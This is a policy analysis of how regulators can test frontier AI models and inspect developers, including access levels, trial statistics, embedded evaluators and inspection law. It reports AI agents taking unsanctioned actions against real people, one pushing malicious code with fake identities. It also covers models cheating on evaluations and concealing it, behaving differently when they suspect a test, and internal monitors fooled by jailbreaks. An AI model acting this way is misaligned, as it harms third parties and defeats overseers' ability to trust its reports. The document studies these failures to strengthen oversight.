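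Charnock and colleagues suggest further precautions from other industries, including background checks, escorts, rooms for reading confidential documents, and accounts that expire automatically. Evaluators should also see only what their task requires. One could test the filters while another reads the training records, so that neither learns the whole method. These measures take up the developer's staff time, and Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the visit.

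Legal duties cover the information evaluators remember after their work ends. Under Article 3 of the implementing regulation, the Commission's experts must keep sensitive information confidential and maintain appropriate security. The EU treaty's duty of professional secrecy also applies to them. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must assess whether the expert has security procedures or access to them. CCIA Europe wanted proof of these procedures to be a strict condition of appointment. That is reasonable for anyone who will work with model weights or dangerous results.

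CCIA Europe also worried that one expert might evaluate several competitors and spread their secrets. That could happen, but Casper and colleagues note that developers' own employees may pose a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. Qualified evaluators are already scarce, and banning them from testing more than one developer would make them even harder to find. Limiting what each evaluator sees and imposing real penalties for leaks would be more practical.

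### Matching access to the question

No regulator has adopted a standard list of the access each test needs. The pairings in the table are a judgment based on these studies. An evaluator who can show that the listed access is too little should be able to ask for more.

| Purpose of the test | Least access that serves it | What less access would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a reported jailbreak still works | Queries to the version on sale, with safeguards on | Whether the fix works in practice |
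| Measure whether a hiring program favors one group | Many queries to the program in use | Small but real differences |
| Find the most a model can do | A version without safeguards, its written reasoning and several weeks, plus retraining if it may be hiding ability | Skills concealed by refusals or underperformance |
| Check that reported answers are genuine | Output probabilities and activations, or direct control of the model | Plausible answers taken from a different input |
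| Look for lies or a hidden objective | Flexible queries first, then activations from at least one layer, then training data | Behavior the model won't admit to |
| Decide whether publishing the weights is safe | Retraining a copy on the developer's machines | Abilities that strangers could restore |
| Find the cause of an incident | Logs, training records and the ability to rerun the model | Why the model acted as it did |
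| Check how well a developer protects its weights | Security systems and records of who used the weights, without queries to the model | Copying that left no trace in the model's answers |

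## Running the test and judging what it shows

Once an order has settled the evaluator's access, the evaluator has to turn the regulator's worry into a test that could support or contradict it. In the case of the chatbot that might help criminals attack a water company, the developer says that the model lacks the skill and that its safeguards would block such a request anyway. Each claim needs its own test.

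### Deciding in advance what would prove the developer wrong

The order should state each claim and the result that would refute it. The first claim might be that the model, without safeguards, can't take control of the pumps on a simulated water company's network. One verified success in 20 runs would refute it. The second might be that users can't get the version on sale to help them take control of such pumps. It would be refuted if three testers got that help within ten working days.

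If evaluators don't decide before a test which results would change their decision, people decide what the results mean after seeing them. Mowshowitz (2026) complains about this in Anthropic's biology tests in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. In one trial, graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. No submission has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached its next biology threshold. Mowshowitz agrees, but asks what higher number would have changed the decision. A typical sign of this mistake is a series of reports in which the scores keep rising but the conclusion is always that the model has not yet reached the threshold.

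When nobody knows enough to set a numerical threshold, the regulator can still order the test but should treat it as exploratory rather than as a verdict on the developer's claim.

### Choosing tasks and containing the test

A quiz about industrial control software is easy to run, but a model could pass it with textbook knowledge and still be unable to break into anything. The Frontier Model Forum advises reviewers to check for this gap, for example by asking whether a hacking exercise measures real attacking ability or only puzzle-solving. Tasks that last year's harmless models all pass are too easy to distinguish a dangerous one, while tasks on which every model scores zero may give no warning before a model becomes dangerous.

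High scores can also mislead if the developer accidentally trained the model on the test questions, a problem called contamination. The usual sign is that the model does much worse on new questions of the same difficulty.

Some tasks are impossible, as many were in the benchmark behind the Hugging Face break-in. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a hacking test that had no solution because of a configuration mistake. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. Having a person first solve each task by the intended route would catch most of these errors.

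The evaluator also has to let the model show what it can do without letting it reach real people or systems. AISI failed to do this in July. It ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters off. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the most serious case, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

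AISI found no resulting harm and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behavior had started three days earlier. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran, so it relied on its general security monitoring to catch the problem. Some of the instructions had also misled the agent by implying that it couldn't succeed within the rules.

Other evaluators have made similar mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models got into real companies' systems during tests built by one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents, which dated from January, so a containment failure can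 go unnoticed for months. Evaluators should check the network connections for themselves before the model starts, and have someone watch the runs live.

Such a failure also delays a regulator that relies on one testing body. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and could resume most of its testing only around October 1, after it had tightened its internet controls, added live monitoring and revised how it designs evaluations, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

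### Drawing out the model's full ability

Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model's best performance. When elicitation is weak, a dangerous model can look harmless. Suppose the model can take over the simulated pumps in 10% of attempts. An evaluator who tries once has a 90% chance of missing this, and would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of seeing at least one success. Poor tools, vague instructions or a low limit on computing power can also hide the ability.

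Outside evaluators are especially likely to underestimate what a model can do. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that some headline results depended on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks, large computing budgets, or settings that the public interface doesn't offer. An outsider who gets a lower score may simply have a worse set-up. A score that is still rising when the test ends is one sign of weak elicitation. The evaluator should ask for the developer's best set-up, then give the model more time and attempts until the score stops rising.

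Cheating causes the opposite error. Every model that AISI checked for cheating attempted it, for instance by searching the internet for the solution. When asked afterward, the models didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Cheating also significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. The best sign of cheating is a correct answer without the work that should have produced it, so AISI has people read transcripts before it publishes capability results. This slows testing, so a regulator that sets a very short deadline may get a number that nobody has checked.

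### Testing the safeguards separately

A model may refuse a task it has the skill to do, so the regulator needs the results of both the skill test and the safeguard test. If the model has the skill and the safeguards hold, the main danger is that someone steals the weights or removes the safeguards. If the safeguards fail, customers can misuse that skill now. A model without the skill does little harm even with weak safeguards, although the developer should repair them before releasing a stronger model.

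When testers fail to get past a system's safeguards, they often overstate how strong the safeguards are. They should report how long they tried, how skilled they were and which version they attacked. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, did well in long tests before launch, but Amazon found a way around them within days of the release. If the same prompts start getting consistently different replies during a test, the developer has probably changed a filter.

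### What 300 clean trials can rule out

Models give varying answers to the same prompt, so evaluators have to repeat their trials. Suppose they try to get help with the attack 300 times and the safeguards hold every time. If the safeguards failed 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. So the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no more than about 1%.

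Under the statistical rule of three, if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about 3/*n*.

| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible | Failures allowed in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 10 |

A product with 10 million uses a day could therefore pass the 300-trial test and still fail 100,000 times a day if every use were an attempt to attack a water company. Most customers aren't trying to do that, but if one use in 10,000 were such an attempt, a 1% failure rate would let through 10 of the 1,000 attempts each day.

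Whether 3 million trials are practical depends on the task. They would cost $30,000 if each were a short question costing a cent. They would cost about $500 million at $168 each, which was GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the hardened British network.

### Why danger is easier to show than safety

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, but usually neither is true. Suppose the 300 trials consist of 10 tricks, each worded in 30 ways. If all the wordings of a trick succeed or fail together, the evaluators have only 10 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 26%.

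Attackers also keep trying, learn from each refusal and share what works, so their prompts aren't a random sample from a tester's list. A trick the testers never thought of won't appear in their results, however many trials they run of the tricks they know, but it could account for most attacks in the week after someone posts it online.

One genuine success is enough to show that a model can do something, and repeated successes can show that it does so reliably. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs on the British network imply a success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence, if the runs were independent. A failed attempt could mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the evaluators chose poor tools or stopped too early.

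Even so, a success shows danger only under the conditions of the test. A model tested without its safeguards might take over an undefended network but fail against a real company with security staff.

Evaluators can learn more from a negative result by testing a bottleneck, a step that every route to the harm requires. If a model repeatedly fails at that step despite good tools and plenty of time, evaluators don't have to test every complete attack. But this works only if experts are right that the step can't be avoided.

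### When a model suspects a test

A test may also differ from real use because the model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. This matters most when the regulator wants to know how a model tends to behave, because the model might behave well only when it suspects a test. It matters less when a model demonstrates a skill, because a model that breaks into a simulated network has that skill whether or not it recognized the network as simulated.

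*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2, 2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96% of cases. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) also reports this figure. It is very high, but the model may not have believed it was being tested or acted on the possibility. A model might also consider this possibility during ordinary work, and without a figure for that, a regulator can't tell how well the model distinguishes tests from ordinary work.

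Anthropic's own measurements support this. In June it wrote that evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 was "significant, and not always verbalized", so searching a model's written reasoning for mentions of a test will miss some cases. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that interpret the model's internal activity and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company barely estimates whether the awareness made behavior better or worse, or by how much. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

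The 96% and the 43% measure different things, so they don't conflict. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. A regulator should therefore check what each figure measures before comparing them.

How awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior matters more to a regulator than how often the model is aware, but there is little evidence on this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a tentative experiment that added one line to a task, stating that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a few days' work on one artificial task, but if the result held elsewhere, a test that was easy to recognize as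 a test could understate the newer model's cheating about fivefold.

*SayDo* (2026), which tested AI models that control simulated robots, found a smaller difference. Of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's runs on hazardous tasks, 24% were unsafe when the model voiced suspicion of a test, compared with 39% when it did not. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, since some scenarios may be both safer and easier to recognize as tests. Recognizing a test can also lead a model to act unsafely. In one run, a model recognized the simulation, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and went ahead with the hazardous pour.

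This uncertainty makes it hard to check whether a developer has fixed bad behavior. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, after AISI's July incident, Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why newer models behaved better. Better training could explain the improvement, but so could greater awareness of being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) raises the same question about OpenAI's training to stop models from scheming, or covertly pursuing their own aims. The training reduced covert behavior but also made the models more aware of their situation.

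A regulator can order tests of the same scenario in several forms, including one that closely resembles ordinary work and one that openly announces a test. If the model behaves much better in the announced test, that good result shouldn't count for much. The evaluator can also compare the results with records of real use, where privacy rules allow.

Bad behavior should still count even if the model thought the situation was simulated. In reruns of AISI's incident, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behavior as important evidence of a fault.

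### Reproducing the key results and reporting their limits

A second team should repeat any test whose result could lead to a serious decision. The Frontier Model Forum reports that assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Repeating a test often exposes errors in the original, biased scoring, or a result that depends on small changes in wording.

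Some disagreement is due to chance. If a model succeeds in 6 of 20 runs for the first team and 10 of 20 for the second, the teams may have measured the same ability. They should run more trials before arguing about methods.

The final report has to state the conditions under which its conclusion holds. For the water company test, these would include the model version, the tools, the number of attempts and the testers' skill. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds, such as when the developer gives the model new tools. A regulator could write this rule into the order so that nobody cites an old result to support a changed product.

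Good evaluators also report what their method could have missed. In a study of whether models sabotage their users' work, AISI warned that its tests might not catch a model that sabotages work only when it is confident of success. Summaries often omit such warnings and turn "we found no sabotage" into "the model doesn't sabotage".

Uncertainty should sometimes change the conclusion itself. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned behavior would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing its greater uncertainty after the incidents in hacking tests.

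### Whether the methods can carry legal weight

Many people who do or commission this testing think the methods are immature. The Frontier Model Forum points out that there are no technical standards for frontier capability tests, which makes results hard to compare, and that few organizations can do the work rigorously. Its members are the developers that a mandate would bind, so they have a reason to stress these weaknesses, but academics have found similar ones. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) says that most existing approaches to evaluating AI lack evidence that they are usable or effective. The researchers tried their own approach on only two systems, a document-tagging tool and a program for allocating housing help, from which we can learn little about frontier models.

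AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AISI isn't seeking to mandate requirements for developers, but that it hopes to help establish practices that could later inform formal standards.

Brundage and colleagues would start auditing before the science is complete. They recommend the lowest of their four levels of assurance, roughly the best of current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI. The leading companies would soon move to the second level, where auditors see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements. Waiting for mature standards would delay some of what evaluators need to learn, since they find out which methods fail partly by using them.

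Both sides have a point, because the same test can be good enough for one decision and far too weak for another. The standards in the table follow from the errors described above, and no law sets them out.

| Decision | Evidence that should be enough | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Order another test | One specific result that nobody can explain | Some weeks of staff time |
| Require a fix | A failure that a second team has reproduced | Unneeded work, and perhaps more refusals of harmless requests |
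| Block a release | A reproduced failure under realistic conditions that adds serious danger beyond existing tools | Customers and the developer lose a useful product |
| Certify a model as safe | More than current tests can provide | False confidence in a dangerous model |

Requiring another test takes less certainty than imposing a block. Suppose a fault would cause $1 billion of harm, and either measure would prevent it. A $1 million test is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above 0.1%, while a $100 million block is worthwhile only if that chance is above 10%. An odd result from a rushed evaluation could easily be enough to justify the test but far from enough to justify the block.

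The required certainty falls as the possible harm grows. If the fault could cause $100 billion of harm, a 0.1% chance would also justify the block. But current tests can hardly distinguish a 0.1% chance from zero, and an official could use this argument to block almost anything. A short delay while a second team checks the result is often better than either a ban or an immediate release.

No number of clean trials can prove a model safe. A licensing law would therefore have to set an achievable standard, such as a qualified team finding no serious fault after a stated amount of work, and the license shouldn't describe the model as safe.

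## Inspecting a company on site

Testing a model reveals little about how its developer behaves. Even if the chatbot in the water company case passes every test of its safeguards, the regulator still doesn't know whether the developer runs the same filters for all its customers, whether a contractor could copy the weights, or whether an engineer reported a flaw in June and never got a reply. To find out, someone has to look at the company's systems and records and talk to its staff.

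### What a model test leaves out

In the most detailed public example, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic's offices in March 2026 attacking part of the system that monitors the AI agents Anthropic uses internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that changing a single setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, which made monitoring much less likely. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. The system also missed subagents (agents that another agent starts), and simple jailbreaks fooled the monitors even after a warning about the attack. Testing Claude through its public interface would not have revealed these flaws.

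Company statistics can hide similar gaps. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal agent traffic, but its monitors of models' reasoning did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face break-in. An inspector could have asked which activities the monitoring left out.

Inspectors can check who has access to the model weights by comparing the list of authorized accounts with the list of current employees. To see how a company uses its models internally, they can review each agent's permissions. Anthropic reports that it runs only some of its internal agents in sandboxes (isolated environments), so an inspector would want to know what the others can access. Inspectors can also pick several warnings from staff and find out who read each one and what changed.

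### An inspection, step by step

Suppose an employee tells the regulator that a developer switched off its monitoring for a week to speed up a training run.

The regulator first decides whether to give notice. Notice helps when inspectors need particular staff or equipment, but it also gives a company time to delete or tidy its records. Here the inspectors should arrive unannounced, with a written order that states what they may examine and why.

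Inspectors secure the records before interviewing anyone. The company has to suspend automatic deletion, and inspectors watch its staff export that week's logs from the live system. They can then take a digital fingerprint of each file, which will no longer match if anyone edits the file. They should also look for gaps in the records. In the Hugging Face case, investigators estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts because of resets and early terminations.

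Inspectors should start by interviewing the people who operate the monitoring, since their managers may know only what the policy requires. They should interview each person without a manager present and ask about specific events, such as what happened after the last alarm. They should interview the whole team, so that nobody can tell who made the report.

The logs will probably be too long to read in full, so inspectors can read a random sample. The rule of three is more reliable here than for jailbreaks, because old log entries don't change in response to the inspection. But if only one entry in 50,000 recorded the theft of the weights, a sample of 300 would have only a 0.6% chance of including it. So inspectors also need to search for suspicious entries, such as large transfers at night.

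Next, the inspectors ask staff to demonstrate the procedure. They might run a harmless agent that tries to open a forbidden file, and time how long the alarm takes to reach a person. Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its monitoring, so the company could learn as much from this test as the regulator does.

Before leaving, the inspectors tell the company what they found, so that it can correct factual errors and fix anything urgent. Their written report should separate what they saw from what staff told them, and list anything the company refused to provide.

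### The argument for evaluators who stay

Charnock, Williams and colleagues want evaluators to work inside frontier companies continuously. A developer's internal systems change constantly, so a copy built for remote testers may soon differ from the systems in use. Evaluators who are already inside can also investigate an incident without first negotiating legal terms.

Charnock and colleagues also argue that deep access is safer on site, because remote testers need passwords or access keys that a thief could use from anywhere. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys this year, although that key gave access only to public models.

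Their proposals cover seven choices.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Any risky part of the company's work | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on those agents, and model alignment |
| Sources of information | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the access of employees who do similar work |
| Duration | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
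| Timing | When the developer chooses, periodic, after an event, or unannounced | Targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes, besides the continuous work |
| Terms | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agreement in advance |
| Publication | Anything from silence to a detailed report | A detailed report at least quarterly |
| Escalation | Nobody, a safety executive, the board, or government | The executive, then the board or a similar body, and later government if they fail to act |

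For a regulator, the escalation plan is the weakest part, because the government would hear of a serious problem only after the company had failed to deal with it. Charnock and colleagues also mention exit clauses that could let a developer withdraw before evaluators publish their findings. A developer would be most tempted to use such a clause when the findings were bad, so a law requiring embedded evaluators shouldn't allow one.

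Charnock and colleagues concede that voluntary assessments could expose willing developers to legal and reputational risks while protecting those that refuse. This is a good argument for making the assessments compulsory, although they mainly suggest managing the risk through confidentiality agreements and limited redactions.

### Resident inspectors at reactors and banks

American nuclear regulation is the closest precedent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has traditionally kept at least two resident inspectors at each operating power plant. They watch repairs and tests, read the plant's records of its own faults, and visit the control room at odd hours. Federal rules require the plant to give them free office space and the same access as its regular employees. Plant staff may not tell colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to, so even resident inspectors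 can make unannounced visits.

Inspectors can grow close to the people they watch, which is a known danger. They see the same staff every day, often live in the same town, and rely on plant employees to explain problems. The NRC has traditionally moved resident inspectors to another site after seven years at most, and it sends visiting specialists to check particular systems.

Even a conscientious resident inspector can miss a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin lining. Resident inspectors had worked there throughout the years of leakage. The NRC's review found that both the agency and the plant had failed to follow up on warning signs. Permanent access was clearly not enough to prevent this, though the review didn't show that friendliness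 between inspectors and plant staff was the cause.

The evidence that inspectors grow close to the companies they inspect is stronger in banking, where federal examiners have long worked inside the largest banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to study why its supervision had failed before the financial crisis. Beim reported that supervisors were too deferential to the banks, and one employee said they saw this happen within three weeks of starting the job. Banks can also withhold information from on-site examiners. JPMorgan Chase had about 65 of them from one regulator when it lost more than $6 billion on trades in 2012, and a Senate investigation found that the bank had left important data out of its reports to them.

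American law bars certain senior bank examiners from taking paid work with a bank they supervised until one year after they leave their job as examiners. This makes it harder for a bank to reward a lenient examiner with a job, but it doesn't address examiners' deference to the bank while they work on site.

### METR and Accenture inside Anthropic

Amodei cited bank supervisors as a precedent when Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September. On September 18 the company announced an arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). The evaluators will be able to watch models in training, follow release decisions and speak directly to employees. Each company expects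 to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report.

Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay for the work directly while saying that pooled or government money would be better. But the companies' other business together may be a bigger problem than the fee. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, $200 million a year would be about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. Anthropic (2025) also announced a separate deal in which about 30,000 Accenture employees would train on Claude and the companies would sell products together. A damning report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales.

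Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a debatable choice by that standard.

Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that doesn't sell Claude to clients, now have equipment and workspace at Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of their conclusions. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

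METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four developers, states that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where marked. Anthropic's reason may be a good one, but the redactions mean the public has to take more on trust. A regulator should receive the unredacted report.

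Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and isn't independent enough, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges is right that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, and a law could fix that. Social ties are harder to address in such a small field, although rotating evaluators would help.

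Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would have a legal right to be on site, so a developer couldn't send them away. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported in early December that California lawmakers also want independent safety auditors stationed inside the companies that build the most advanced models. If such a law let developers choose, pay and dismiss the auditors, it would make Anthropic's arrangement mandatory, but the auditors would be no more independent than they are now.

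### A permanent team or a visit when needed

Suppose a permanent team has six people, while a visit takes the same six people two weeks on site and two weeks of writing.

| | Permanent team | As-needed visit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 312 person-weeks a year | 24 person-weeks per visit |
| Surprise | Low, though staff can't tidy up every day | High, if unannounced |
| Knowledge gained | Deep, including small changes over time | Narrower, with days lost to learning the systems |
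| Independence | At risk from daily contact | Easier to keep, since the team leaves |

A regulator could make 13 visits for the cost of one permanent team, so visits are the better choice for most developers, as long as something prompts the regulator to make them. A permanent team is better where a company's most dangerous work happens internally and changes every week, because outsiders may never get a warning that would prompt a visit.

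Goyal and colleagues describe a similar tradeoff between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with less access but more independence. A regulator can combine the two, as the NRC does. It could keep small resident teams at the few companies with the strongest models, rotate them every year or two, and send different inspectors to investigate specific allegations. The visiting inspectors could also check whether the resident teams had missed something.

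### When American inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, including those of business premises. A company can waive this protection by agreeing to an inspection, so Anthropic's arrangements with METR and Accenture raise no constitutional problem. But a law that forces a company to admit inspectors does raise one, and hiring private evaluators may not avoid the problem, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1989 that railroads testing their workers for drugs under federal rules were acting as agents of the government.

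*Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) set the general rule that inspectors need a warrant to inspect a business if the owner refuses them entry. A federal workplace safety inspector had asked to look around a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho. There had been no complaint, and the owner refused to let the inspector in without a warrant. The Supreme Court sided with the owner but made such warrants fairly easy to get. The inspector doesn't need the level of evidence required for a criminal search, only specific evidence of a violation or a neutral plan for choosing which businesses to inspect. A judge can issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspector can still arrive unannounced.

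This suits as-needed inspections well. An employee's detailed report could be the specific evidence and a random draw among developers could be the neutral plan, but an official's dislike of a company would not qualify as either.

*New York v. Burger* (1987) allows warrantless inspections in "closely regulated" industries. Police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard under a state law aimed at car theft. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions: the government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulation, and the law must substitute for a warrant by making clear to owners what to expect and limiting inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

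Los Angeles relied partly on this exception to defend a rule requiring hotels to show their guest registers to the police on demand. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck the rule down by five votes to four. It said it had recognized only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Because hotels weren't among them, the city had to let owners object to a neutral decision-maker, such as a judge, before penalizing them for refusing. If the police suspected that an owner might tamper with the register, they could guard it in the meantime.

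A lawmaker should assume that inspectors will need either consent or a warrant. A government lawyer could argue that frontier AI is more dangerous than a junkyard, which is true of the worst cases. But the industry has few binding rules and only a short history of regulation, and the Court in *Patel* treated the warrant exception for closely regulated industries as narrow.

Stationing government evaluators permanently at a company is legally riskier than sending them on visits, because no ordinary warrant authorizes an official to stay for years. Nuclear plants accept resident inspectors as a condition of their licenses, but AI developers don't have such licenses. A licensing law could require developers to grant access, though courts limit how far a government can make people give up constitutional rights in return for a permit.

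### What the statute would have to contain

A workable American inspection law would need at least these provisions:

- **Grounds.** The law lists the events that justify an inspection and the method for any random selection, so that a judge can check whether the regulator has followed them.
- **Scope.** The power covers offices, data centers, live systems, records and staff. It also reaches records that a cloud company holds for the developer, since a search of the office might find only laptops.
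- **Warrants and objections.** Inspectors can get an administrative warrant without notice. A company that receives a demand for records can object to a judge before it faces a penalty, but must preserve the records meanwhile.
- **Emergencies.** Inspectors may enter at once if waiting for a judge would risk serious harm, and a judge reviews the entry soon afterward.
- **Staff.** Employees can speak to inspectors privately, and the company may not punish them for it.
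- **Secrecy and reporting.** Inspectors protect trade secrets and privileged legal advice, and send their report to the regulator by a fixed date. The company can correct facts but can't edit the conclusions.

The written order suggested earlier for model tests would include a question, a reason and a deadline, which are much of what a judge needs to issue a warrant.

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Most foreign developers have to appoint a representative in the EU who keeps the technical documents and cooperates with the AI Office. But Article 92 grants access to the model and doesn't mention entering offices, and European officials couldn't search a building in San Francisco without American consent in any case. They would have to rely on documents, remote access and the threat of fines to learn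 who can access an American developer's weights.

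## Acting on the findings

A bad test result only protects people if someone acts on it. Suppose that, in the water company case, three testers get the chatbot, which is already on sale, to help them take control of pumps on a simulated network, and a second team reproduces the result. Customers are still using the chatbot. The law has to specify who is told first, what the public is told, how long the developer has to respond, who judges its fix, and who can switch the model off.

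### Thirty days under the July FRONTIER Act

Under the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the regulator and the developer would get a licensed verifier's report at the same time. If the developer read it first, it could press for softer wording before any official saw the original. If only the regulator got it, the developer would lose days it could have used to repair the filter. The public would get the report last, which makes sense while the attack still works.

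Suppose the report arrives on March 1.

| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| March 4 | If the verifier decided on March 1 that the danger was imminent, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours |
| March 15 | The developer tells the verifier what it has done or will do (14 days) |
| March 22 | The verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough (7 more days) |
| March 31 | The developer sends the regulator a post-assessment report and publishes a redacted copy of the verifier's report (30 days from March 1) |

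The bill requires the post-assessment report to include the verifier's opinion, but it doesn't list the developer's plan among the report's contents. The regulator would have to ask for the plan separately or require it by regulation.

The deadlines are shorter when a verifier withdraws an earlier favorable finding. The developer has 7 days to respond, the verifier has another 7 days to give its opinion, and the regulator must receive both documents within 21 days of the report. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish these reports.

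Neither timetable clearly covers the as-needed assessments under section 5(h). The 14-day deadline and the duty to publish refer to reports under subsection (f), which governs the regular ones. A regulator could argue that an as-needed report is just a regular report delivered early, but adding a sentence to the bill would be safer.

A bigger problem arises if the developer's plan is poor. Suppose the developer meets every deadline but proposes to block only the testers' exact prompts, and the verifier calls this inadequate. The developer owes no fine, because the bill's fines for very large developers in this process are for failures such as denying the verifier access or filing late. The bill leaves the regulator to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory. A developer must also follow its own safety framework, so it would have to repair such flaws if it had promised to in that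 framework. Without a rule or a promise, the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, unless the danger is imminent.

Trahan's revised bill may change these deadlines and fines. Its power to block dangerous models might help, but may not close the gap without binding federal safety standards. Stronger state laws would survive, so a state could make a verifier's recommendations binding. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing models. Such rules could give a regulator specific requirements to enforce.

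### The same finding in Brussels

If the EU's AI Office made this finding in its own evaluation, it wouldn't have to accept the developer's plan. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that Article 93 of the AI Act lets the office require measures ranging from better safeguards to a recall of the model. If the developer offers to repair the filter, the Commission can make that promise legally binding and take no further action.

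Before imposing a fine, the European Commission sends the developer its preliminary findings. The Commission's July regulation gives the developer at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The developer can see the documents the findings mention, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file under a duty of secrecy.

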